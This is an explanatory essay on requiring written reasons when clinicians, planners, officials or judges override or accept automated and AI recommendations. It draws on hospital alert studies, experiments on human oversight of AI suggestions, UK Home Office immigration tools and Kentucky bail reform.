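A hospital that makes doctors explain their overrides collects many explanations. It can use them to find careless prescribing or faulty alerts if they show how the doctors were thinking. Explanations typed just to clear the screen are of little use, even if having to give one changed what the doctor prescribed.

### Four million overrides in Riyadh

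*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 31 months of records from two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors there overrode 4,231,743 of 4,446,730 alerts (95.2%), about 4,500 a day. After overriding an alert, a doctor had to choose a reason from a drop-down menu and could then type an explanation.

Doctors chose the menu option "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.4% they chose "physician approved override", which means only that a doctor overrode the alert. They typed something for about one override in 300, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

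The menu was partly to blame. Its other options included "physician clinical judgement", "physician addressed" and "pharmacist reviewed allergy", which record who looked at the alert. None describes the patient, so doctors could give a medical reason only by typing one. Doctors also chose "physician reviewed drug interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 drug-interaction alerts, so at least 19,510 of those answers must have been for other kinds of alerts.

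Yet most of the overrides seem to have been sound. Two reviewers checked 307 of them against patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. The sample heavily overrepresented rare alerts, and weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the figure to about 87%. Four-fifths of all alerts warned of a duplicate drug. Doctors could set off several of these by combining tablets of different strengths for one dose of warfarin, and they probably saw little point in explaining that each time.

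Allergy alerts were more serious. The reviewers judged only 23 of 37 overrides of ordinary drug-allergy alerts appropriate, and 16 of 37 overrides of alerts for newly recorded allergies. The recorded reasons would have done little to help the hospital find the overrides that were not judged appropriate.

### Reasons that are promises

Some menus offer medical reasons. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors who overrode a serious alert could answer that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose, that the patient had already taken the two drugs together without trouble, or that nothing else was suitable. They could also choose "other" and enter details in a box.

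The researchers reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the results may not hold for more typical prescribers. They judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate, or just under a third. For the rest, they searched the patients' records for evidence that supported the chosen reason.

| Reason given | What the reviewers looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|
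| Will monitor | The right test, ordered in time | 43 of 121 |
| Will adjust dose | A changed dose, or monitoring if the alert gave no dose | 21 of 35 |
| Already tolerated | Enough time on the newer drug for it to build up in the body | 63 of 78 |
| Other, with the box left blank | Any possible reason in the notes | 70 of 80 |

The most common reason was "Will monitor as recommended," which for a patient on warfarin was a promise to order a blood-clotting test within three weeks. Some doctors may have intended to order the test and forgotten, while others may have picked the first acceptable answer, but the log entry is the same in both cases.

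Doctors who chose "other" gave an explanation in only 18 of 98 cases. But the reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for most of the blank cases, and in 47 of those the patient had already taken both drugs together, which was an option on the menu. A blank box therefore doesn't show that the doctor had no reason.

Doctors also mostly gave promises when they overrode the kidney-disease alert from the first section. Four of the alert's five listed reasons were promises to take a later step, such as repeating the blood pressure measurement, and doctors gave one of these four for 661 of the 742 overrides that Samal and colleagues counted.

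In 2019 Adam Wright and colleagues compared the menus of override reasons for drug-interaction alerts at ten US sites. They found 177 different reasons, with 3 to 100 on each site's menu. Some had nothing to do with drug interactions, and in many the doctor promised to do something later. Wright and colleagues recommended alerts that let the doctor take that action immediately.

For example, choosing "will monitor" could create a test order for the doctor to sign. An auditor could check the order without reading the whole chart. The software in the Harvard practices already let doctors order follow-up tests when they overrode an alert, so just offering the order may not be enough.

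### A list or an empty box

Doctors can pick a reason from a menu in seconds, and analysts can count the answers, but a menu includes only the reasons its designer thought of. Doctors who overrode the kidney alert also typed 98 comments. Some gave reasons that were not on the menu: the patient could not tolerate the drug, another doctor was responsible for the treatment, or they disagreed with the advice. A hospital that looked only at the menu answers would have concluded that doctors mostly wanted another blood pressure reading.

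A free-text box accepts any reason, but the reasons people type are often hard to judge. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* examined 560 reasons that 50 clinicians in Chicago wrote in 2019 in response to alerts about opioids, drugs that are risky for older patients, and unnecessary tests. As in the antibiotic trials, colleagues could read the reasons, and if a clinician left the box empty, a note in the record said so.

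The reasons averaged 29 characters, even shorter than the pump planner's 40. Many gave a diagnosis ("anxiety") or a circumstance ("acute pain, short course"), and some contained only the word "discussed". Three doctors rated whether each reason was medically appropriate. They had to discuss 70% of the reasons before settling on a rating, and they rated 65% of all the reasons as uncertain.

This means that a manager can't judge the decisions by reading the reasons alone. The raters saw only the text in the box, and "anxiety" may be enough for a colleague who has the rest of the chart open, so their ratings don't show that 65% of the decisions were doubtful.

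The Chicago clinicians wrote more useful reasons than the doctors in Riyadh, perhaps because colleagues could see them. They also had far fewer to write, with alerts in roughly 16 visits per clinician over eleven months, and their clinics had volunteered for the studies. Even so, they filled in the box for only 64% of the visits in which they had the choice. The share was 76% for opioid alerts and 21% for alerts about unnecessary tests, perhaps because an unexplained opioid prescription looks worse in a patient's record than an unexplained urine test.

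### From a comment to a repair

Even a short comment can reveal a fault in the software. One of the Chicago alerts warned against urine tests for women aged 65 or over whose symptoms were not specific to the urinary tract. A clinician who overrode it wrote "pt has urinary frequency". That symptom is specific to the urinary tract, so the alert would not have appeared if the clinician had already entered it as a diagnosis.

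To turn such a comment into a repair, a hospital would have to do roughly the following:

1. Store the comment with the alert's identifier, the patient, the user and the time.
2. Have someone read all the comments on that alert together and notice that several mention urinary symptoms.
3. Check the patients' records to find out whether the rule is wrong, the record was missing something, or the clinician misunderstood the advice.
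4. Change whatever is at fault. Here, the alert could let the clinician add the symptom to the record with one click.
5. Watch whether the comments stop, and tell the people who wrote them what changed.

The third step matters because a complaint about an alert isn't proof of a fault. If several doctors write that a drug combination is harmless, the alert may be wrong, or the doctors may share a misconception. If they do, the hospital should keep the rule and improve the explanation in the alert.

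In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron and colleagues tested ways of choosing which alerts to investigate at a Boston hospital group. They read comments on 120 alert rules and judged 62 broken. Ranking the rules by number of comments was no better than random order, but searching for words that suggested annoyance worked much better. The comments exposed faults in about a quarter of the rules then in use.

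A hospital can also find faulty alerts without comments. At Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues started from override rates and asked a panel of staff to explain them. One alert about the emergency department was appearing by accident when someone from an outpatient clinic opened a patient's record. The override rate showed which alert to look at but not why people were dismissing it, so a comment such as "I don't work in the emergency department" would have saved the panel some time.

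If nobody reads the comments, the same faulty alert keeps coming back. A doctor who has explained the fault three times without result has good reason to type just "S" the fourth time. By the time a manager looks at the comments, they may contain so little useful information that the manager decides they aren't worth reading.

Reading the typed reasons need not take long. At 15 seconds each, all 13,461 typed entries from Riyadh would take one person 56 hours, spread over more than two and a half years. Investigating and fixing the alerts would take much longer. A hospital that can't spare anyone for that work should probably make the box optional, unless it wants to keep the requirement for its effect on prescribing.

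### What US certification rules require

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the US government's voluntary certification programme for health-record software. According to ONC's guide to the rules, *Decision support interventions* (2024), certified software must let users give electronic feedback on evidence-based decision support. The regulation also requires the software to let authorised staff export the feedback along with the alert, the action taken, the user, the date and the location.

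The feedback requirement does not cover predictive decision support. The web version of the guide, ONC's *decision support interventions*, defines such support as technology whose models "derive relationships from training data" to produce an output such as a prediction or recommendation. So software that shows a warning based on a published guideline must accept feedback on it, but a risk score from a trained model does not need a feedback box.

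In December 2025, ASTP/ONC (2025) proposed large cuts to the certification rules. The proposal kept the feedback requirement, changing only its paragraph number, but removed developers' duties to tell users how a decision-support tool was built and tested and to manage the risks of predictive tools. The agency argued, among other things, that it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever looked at the information about how tools were built. Many hospitals might also find it hard to show that anyone reads their override comments.

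ONC published its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on October 28, 2026. Most of it takes effect on December 27, and the older text applies until then. Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that the rule cuts 14 certification criteria and revises seven. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the rule removes both duties the agency had proposed to drop. If the final wording also follows the proposal on feedback, certified software will still have to collect comments and make them exportable.

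These rules set conditions for software. They don't oblige a hospital to read the comments or act on them.

### A record of refusals only

The pump screen collects reasons only for rejections. In the first section's example, the planner with the text box rejected 10 of 100 recommendations, one of them by mistake, and accepted 11 that led to needless replacements.

An auditor who reads the month's reasons can find the mistaken rejection and question the planner about it, but won't find the 11 needless replacements there, because accepting those recommendations left no written reason. If this happens every month, the planner learns that only a rejection can lead to an awkward conversation. In the earlier model, this raises the penalty for a mistaken rejection, so the planner will accept even more bad recommendations.

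The company could correct this by also checking a random sample of the acceptances. The planner accepted 90 recommendations, of which 11 were wrong, so a sample of 25 would include about three wrong ones.

In hospitals, the missing explanations are usually for orders that doctors cancelled. Research on overrides has a similar gap. Slight and colleagues reviewed a sample of the overrides in their practices but none of the 9,883 alerts that doctors accepted, and Alsaidan and colleagues also checked only overrides. These studies can show how often doctors wrongly overrode an alert, but not how often they wrongly followed one. The Chicago study points out that comments also can't reveal an alert that should have appeared but didn't.

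The gap matters even more if a developer uses the log to retrain the software. Suppose the developer labels every accepted recommendation as right and every rejected one as wrong. With the text box, 9 of the 20 bad recommendations are labeled wrong and the other 11 are labeled right. With two plain buttons, the planner had rejected 16 of the 20, along with 8 good ones. The text box gave the developer written explanations for nine errors and fewer good recommendations among the rejections, but it missed seven errors that the plain buttons would have recorded.

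Those seven are unlikely to be a random selection. A planner can easily write "sensor not reset" but doesn't want "the reading looks odd to me" on file. The developer may therefore correct the faults that are easy to describe and leave the ones that only an experienced planner would suspect.

Outcomes are a better source of information on accepted recommendations. The engineers who remove a pump can see whether it was worn out and could record this for every replacement. The developer would then learn about all 11 needless replacements without asking the planner to write anything.

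### When software drafts the reason

A language model could write the reason for the user. With access to the maintenance log, it might fill the planner's box with "Bearing replaced Monday, vibration sensor not reset since", and the planner would only have to click Submit. Rejecting the recommendation would then take about 4 seconds instead of 18.6, based on the keystroke estimates in the first section, if the planner didn't stop to read the draft. This would remove most of the extra friction of declining and leave a fuller record than most people write.

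The record would be harder to interpret, though. An auditor who finds "Gjgfh" in the box knows that the doctor gave no reason, but a fluent sentence about the patient's kidneys could have been submitted by a doctor who agreed with it or by one who never read it. To distinguish these cases, the system would at least have to store the draft separately from the user's edits. A developer who retrained the software on unedited drafts would partly be training it on its own output.

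Supplying a ready-made reason could also remove a benefit of the box that doesn't depend on the record. The students who had to justify their decisions about AI writing suggestions adopted fewer flawed suggestions, even though many of their reasons were superficial. Writing a reason may have made them look at the suggestion again, and submitting a ready-made one might not have that effect.

A company could test for this by occasionally putting a false fact in a draft and counting how many planners correct it. It should also ask why the draft comes so late. If the software can detect that nobody reset the sensor, it could show the planner this next to the recommendation, before the planner chooses either button.

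## Effort on accepting, on rejecting, or on both: experiments with AI suggestions

As the first section explained, a text box on Reject can make planners want stronger grounds before they reject a recommendation, or it can help them tell good recommendations from bad ones. To separate these two effects, several researchers have planted errors among an AI's suggestions and tested what happens when accepting, rejecting or both take extra work.

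### Telling a moved threshold from better judgement

Signal detection theory, a psychological account of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two effects. Suppose every recommendation leaves the planner with some doubt, and the planner rejects it when that doubt passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap because some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. A tiresome text box raises the threshold, so the planner rejects fewer recommendations of both kinds, while opening the maintenance log makes it easier to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

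The standard version assumes that doubt follows a bell curve in each group, with the same spread. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is called d-prime (d′). It can be calculated from two rejection rates:

d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations rejected) − z(share of right recommendations rejected).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A planner who rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often has a d′ of zero. A second number, c, is minus the average of the same two z values. It gives the position of the line, and a higher c means more reluctance to reject.

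The table applies this to the first section's pump screen, with 20 wrong recommendations in every 100.

| Screen | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain buttons | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Text box, planner more reluctant | 9 of 20 | 1 of 80 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Text box, planner checks the log | 18 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

The reluctant planner catches only 9 errors instead of 16, although d′ hasn't changed. Someone who rejected everything would catch all 20. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, warns that a test that scores only caught errors rewards suspicion. It recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and counting false alarms too.

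The same paper gives a formula for the best place to draw the line. In the notation of the pump example, the planner should reject when that degree of doubt is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a right one, where

β = (number right / number wrong) × (R / A).

With 80 right suggestions, 20 wrong ones and equal losses for both kinds of error, the best β is 4. A planner with a d′ of 2.1 who used that threshold would make about 10 errors in 100. The plain buttons and the reluctant planner both produce 12, because the threshold is too low in the first case and too high in the second. A requirement less burdensome than the text box could therefore have reduced errors slightly without improving the planner's judgement.

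Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this framework for people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Few of the experiments below report d′, but most give enough figures to estimate it roughly.

### When only rejecting takes work

The large experiment in *Bias in the Loop* comes closest to the pump screen. Its 2,784 online participants looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, "according to the AI", and participants had to mark it correct or incorrect. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures themselves. Half of the participants also had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect.

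Everyone saw ten tables, but the researchers scored only the last seven, in which four of the AI's figures were wrong and three were right. Participants who had to supply the value marked fewer figures as incorrect. They missed more of the AI's errors and raised fewer false alarms, as one would expect if the extra work had made them more reluctant to mark a figure as incorrect.

Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028), but it did not differ in a regression controlling for participants' age, attitudes and time spent. The paper's abstract mentions the missed errors but not overall accuracy, so someone who read only the abstract might conclude that the requirement made people worse at the task, which the results don't support.

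Because wrong figures outnumbered right ones, accuracy could rise only if the false-alarm rate fell by at least a third more than the miss rate rose. Having to enter a value may have served as a check as well as a deterrent, since a participant who suspects a figure but can't find a better one in the table has a good reason to reconsider.

One unusual table may also have contributed. The AI's figure for BlackBerry was right, but participants had to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see why, and only 21% judged it correctly. Anything that discouraged people from rejecting it would have improved the score on that table.

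In most workplaces, far fewer than four in seven suggestions are wrong, so the balance between the two kinds of error would be different. The fall in false alarms would count for more, and the same change in behaviour would have a better effect on overall accuracy. It could still do more harm than good if a missed error is much more harmful than a needless correction.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect, and neither did making the AI right or wrong on all of the first three tables. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who had expressed more scepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also raised more false alarms.

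Participants' knowledge also mattered, because friction can't give people knowledge they lack. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or made-up figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the task's rules on what to count.

To keep the extra work from discouraging corrections, *Bias in the Loop* recommends that organisations have one group judge the AI's answers and another correct the answers the first group flags. Rejecting an answer then takes the first group no longer than accepting it.

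### A reason for every decision

The experiment by Tao and colleagues is the best evidence against the effort model's prediction that equally long explanations for both answers leave decisions unchanged.

Students in a university data science course drafted a short research proposal, and a language model returned eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the other four each had a planted flaw: a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. Another 64 also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

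Students accepted 65% of flawed and 81% of sound suggestions without reasons, and 41% and 86% with them, as reported in the first section. These rates imply that d′ rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. The d′ values are only an illustration, because the rates are averages over students who surely differed in ability and caution. But acceptance of flawed suggestions fell while acceptance of sound ones rose, which a change of threshold alone can't produce.

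Extra clicks don't seem to explain the improvement. A third group could accept all eight suggestions at once, as in commercial writing assistants, and 32% of them did. Among students who had to click on each suggestion separately, 31% accepted all eight. Among those who had to give reasons, 16% did, although the difference from the clicking group fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068).

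Students who accepted every suggestion took a median of 53 seconds when they did not have to give reasons and 123 seconds when they did. The other students took 121 and 297 seconds, respectively. Requiring reasons thus added about three minutes for this second group over eight suggestions, and the average student rejected roughly one more flawed suggestion.

The time students spent writing reasons looks reasonable only because half of the suggestions were flawed. If one in 20 had been flawed and students had responded in the same way, they would have spent about half an hour writing reasons for each additional flaw they caught. Tao and colleagues chose the high proportion to observe enough mistakes in one session, and they warn against treating the acceptance rates as estimates for everyday use.

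Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". Only 14 of the students who rejected the suggestion with the dubious theory mentioned that the theory might be false. Another 18 rejected it solely because it didn't fit their argument, a reason that would also have led them to reject a genuine theory that challenged their argument.

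Besides making students look again at each suggestion, the requirement may simply have slowed them down, or made them suspect that some suggestions were wrong. General suspicion would probably have made students reject more of the sound suggestions too, and they didn't. To separate the effect of thinking from the effect of extra time, Tao and colleagues propose adding a group that must write something equally long without evaluating the suggestion.

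The study covers one ungraded activity in one course, and nobody assessed whether the revised proposals were better. Students who already knew the relevant theories were also best able to notice a false one. Tao and colleagues worry that required reasons might mostly help people who are already well prepared, but they couldn't test this because the activity was anonymous.

### Work before the advice appears

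A designer can also make people do some work before they see the advice. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to go through a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Results there have been mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after training in such strategies, and a study of medical students in which training made no difference.

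In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, choose their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

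When the AI was wrong, participants picked the ingredient it named 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, a large improvement but still below the 49% achieved by people working on the same meals without any AI.

Participants gave correct answers for 57% of all meals with forcing and 56% without it, which was not a significant difference. These totals imply that correct answers fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals the AI got right. Those meals made up three-quarters of the total, so the five-point loss nearly cancelled the 19-point gain on the meals the AI got wrong. The same rough arithmetic suggests that d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and that participants also became more willing to reject advice in general.

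Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion also had to choose the right ingredient from about ten, and roughly half of them chose another wrong one. The pump planner's task is easier, because rejecting a needless replacement is already the right decision.

Two of the three forcing designs put the extra work on accepting. In one, people have to click to see the AI's suggestion before they can follow it. In the other, they choose an answer first and have to change it to accept a different suggestion. The third design makes everyone wait 30 seconds, whatever they decide. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, so the experiment doesn't show that it matters whether the extra work falls only on accepting or on both choices.

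When the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less, which gives a company a commercial reason to avoid those designs. The strictest measure was whether participants chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute when the AI was wrong. On that measure, only participants who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

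Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. The group that answered only the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but it differed significantly only from the group that considered only changed steps. No group differed significantly from the people who did neither, although the abstract reports that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively.

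The regression contradicts the simple averages in two ways. In the regression, questions about assumptions more than halved the odds of an accurate verdict compared with no questions, but the averages show that group as the most accurate. The regression also shows the tasks with planted errors as easier than the others, but the averages show they were harder. The analysis may have coded accurate and inaccurate verdicts the wrong way round, in which case the regression would support the abstract. Until someone clears this up, the study is weak evidence in either direction.

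Another drawback of making people decide first is that they become attached to their answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people's own answer, they rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.4, and explanations from the AI did not consistently raise it.

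Berger and colleagues suggest moving the extra work to somebody else. The first person and the AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In calculations from the same data, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. Nobody has to judge a recommendation or explain a rejection, but the method needs a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

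### Being answerable for accuracy or for using the AI

In the antibiotic trial, the prospect of colleagues reading a doctor's reason seemed to matter more than the effort of typing it. Psychologists had studied a similar pressure in people working with automated aids, whose typical mistakes are overlooking a problem because the aid didn't flag it and following the aid's advice when other information contradicts it.

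In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people made fewer of these mistakes when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a university thesis, Wilkins cites the study as evidence that accountability improves performance, but considers it unclear how far older findings, which mostly concern dealings between people, apply to automation.

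Professional pilots responded differently in *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Pilots of highly automated aircraft flew simulated scenarios, and telling them they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Those who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were more likely to check the automation. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The instruction may also have added little because professionals already feel accountable for their decisions.

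Whether people follow AI advice also depends on what they have to answer for. The freelancers described earlier switched to an AI's answer less often when an evaluator could see them do it. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, found a similar effect even when the observer had no say over pay or future work. The 220 participants identified blurred images and could change their answers to match the AI's. Afterwards, everyone joined a short video call to learn whether they had won an accuracy bonus. Half knew beforehand that the researcher would also review how often they had switched and compare it with the average.

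Expecting to be reviewed in that way reduced switching by 4.5 percentage points and accuracy by 2.7 points. A company that wants careful decisions should probably review whether planners were right, because reviewing how often they agree with the software could push them to disagree for show.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments compares requiring a reason only for accepting with requiring one only for rejecting in the same task. *Bias in the Loop* added work to rejecting, in a task that involved typing a number, while Tao and colleagues added work to both answers, in a task that involved explaining a judgement. The difference in results could come from the kind of work, the participants or the share of planted errors as easily as from which answers required extra work.

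A better test would randomly assign specialists to four versions of the same screen, requiring written reasons for accepting a suggestion, for rejecting it, for both, or for neither. If written reasons only move the threshold, d′ should be the same in all four versions, but specialists who had to explain rejections would miss more errors, and those who had to explain acceptances would raise more false alarms.

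If writing a reason improves judgement, the version that requires reasons for accepting should produce much of the benefit, because someone about to accept a flawed recommendation would have to justify it in writing. That person would not have to give a reason if the box appeared only on Reject.

The participants would need to be people who make such decisions for a living. A student can write eight reasons once, but a specialist whose software is right 95% of the time would have to write reasons for accepting about 95 of every 100 recommendations, and might soon enter only a stock reply such as "agreed". The trial would also have to be large. If one recommendation in 20 contained a planted error, a specialist who reviewed 100 recommendations would have only five errors to catch or miss.

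*Bias in the Loop* raises the possibility that loan officers would correct an AI's credit recommendations less often if each rejection required extra documentation. But its participants each judged ten tables and were not responsible for any loans.

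## Officials and judges who must explain a departure

The Home Office tool from the first section, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), picks out immigration cases for staff to act on. Staff have to give a reason only when they reject a recommendation. An official who wrongly accepts one loses very little, while the migrant suffers and may never learn that software played a part.

### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

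Privacy International obtained training materials for IPIC after a year of freedom-of-information requests. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates freedom of information and data protection in the UK, and the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), on a request for IPIC documents, quotes the Home Office's own description of the tool. Put together, the two accounts give roughly this procedure:

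1. Rules written by Home Office staff search the department's records and propose an action to consider next for each person who meets certain conditions.
2. Managers can narrow the list to suit current priorities, and IPIC puts the results in order.
3. A caseworker considers each recommendation, accepting it if the action is appropriate and rejecting it if not.
4. A caseworker who rejects must give an explanation. One who accepts need not.
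5. To make an accepted action happen, staff still have to enter it in the department's main casework system.
6. The caseworker can change either answer afterwards, but has longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

The fifth step makes it harder to tell whether accepting or rejecting takes more effort, because entering an accepted action may take longer than explaining a rejection. But the department employs caseworkers to enter actions, and doing so may help them meet their targets, while explaining a rejection probably earns them no credit. Entering an action also doesn't require them to put a doubt in writing.

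Because rejections have a longer time limit, a caseworker has more time to change a rejection to an acceptance than the reverse. This may be because changing the answer in IPIC might not undo an action that staff have already entered in the main system. The department may also collect explanations for rejections to find faulty rules, as hospitals can do with override comments. Neither of these would make it easier for a caseworker to notice and reverse a bad acceptance.

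A related tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, gives officials even less discretion. It helps them decide every three months whether a migrant on bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* explains that reviewers can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation, which is typically to keep the tag or to switch to a tracking device that isn't fitted to the body. The tool also calculates a "harm score" that sets how long the person must wear the tag before they can switch. Reviewers can reject the recommendation with some effort, but the score seems to take effect without anyone approving it.

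### The complaint and the regulator's response

Privacy International first warned that officials with heavy backlogs might approve IPIC's recommendations without much thought, because scrutinising and rejecting one takes so much more work. On 18 August 2025 it complained formally to the ICO about both tools. It argues that the one-sided explanation and the unequal time limits are "design nudges" that discourage proper scrutiny, and that the Home Office is breaking data protection law. It wants the ICO to order the department to stop processing people's data with the tools, or at least to make them comply with the law.

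The Home Office says that staff make the decisions. It told the ICO that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, that it encourages staff to reject an action they consider inappropriate, and that it checks a random sample of data from its rules every year. It also says that IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should take up next, and does not recommend whether to grant or refuse an application or bail.

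The effect of requiring an explanation only for rejections depends heavily on that last point. Suppose acting against the wrong person does 40 units of harm and wrongly passing over a case does 10. In the earlier model, an official should then reject any recommendation with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the official feels only a tenth of either loss, and writing an explanation feels as bad as losing 2 units, the threshold rises to 60%. If entering an accepted action also feels as bad as losing 1 unit, the threshold is 40%, still twice what it should be. But if an acceptance only moves a file up the queue and somebody later decides the case afresh, a mistaken acceptance does much less than 40 units of harm.

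Privacy International doubts that the tool's role is so limited. The training materials it obtained refer to recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens can stay in the UK after Brexit. A recommendation about a deportation case could still be only a suggestion to review that case next. But an official who opens a file because the software has proposed a particular action begins the review with that proposal in mind.

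In a 2024 decision, the ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC as providing only recommendations, which staff are free to reject. The case concerned whether the department could keep parts of the IPIC documents secret on the grounds that people might use them to avoid enforcement, and the ICO agreed that it could. It did not have to decide whether officials review the recommendations properly in practice.

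After the 2025 complaint, Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into it. The campaign group's case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, records no decision. In *Automated Discrimination*, an October report for the Open Rights Group, Chiusi (2026) still lists IPIC among the Home Office's tools and calls it opaque.

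Measuring how often officials accept the recommendations, and checking how often they should have, would settle the factual dispute. A screen's design gives a reason to suspect rubber-stamping but can't prove it.

The Home Office has already had problems with another system that made it hard for staff to challenge its output. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes Helios, a border watch-list system that the department introduced in October 2024. Before then, a dedicated team corrected wrong records immediately. Under Helios, border staff had to ask the owner of the original data to make the correction, but the department gave them no proper way to do so. It also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, so the recipients could hardly tell whose record was wrong.

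In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change anything. The department didn't set up a temporary reporting system until a year later. It also acknowledged that staff may not have reported some errors because they didn't know how. Some people were wrongly detained for extra checks at the border because of inaccurate records. The number of reported errors would have made the data look far better than it was. A low rejection rate in IPIC could be misleading in the same way.

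### A presumption of release in Kentucky

American bail law has a longer history of requiring officials to justify a departure. Kentucky's 2011 law, described earlier, set a presumption of release without payment for defendants at low or moderate risk. A presumption is a starting point that the decision-maker must adopt unless there is a good reason not to. A judge in Kentucky could depart from it by saying a phrase such as "flight risk".

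Some states require more. Under New Jersey's bail reform, in force since 2017, a judge whose release order departs from the risk assessment's recommendation must explain why in the order itself, where the defendant's lawyer can read it.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied the effects of the Kentucky law using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges substantially changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. These changes eroded over the next few years as judges returned to their previous habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased along with releases.

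This result is compatible with the large effect that Albright found, though the two sound very different. Albright looked at whether judges required money bail in cases close to the cut-off between risk levels. A defendant who would have paid bail gets out either way, so dropping the requirement affects only whether those who couldn't have paid are jailed.

The return to old habits suggests that requiring a reason may have little lasting effect if giving one takes no thought. A judge who has to say "flight risk" for the first time might consider whether it is true, but by the hundredth time the phrase is a routine part of setting bail, much like the programmer's click on Allow. Another possible explanation is that judges came to find the risk levels less persuasive.

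Departures also differed by race. In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that the gap between Black and white defendants' rates of release without money bail widened after the law. This was partly because judges in whiter counties followed the new presumption more often. The same judge was also more likely to depart from it for a Black defendant at moderate risk than for a similar white one.

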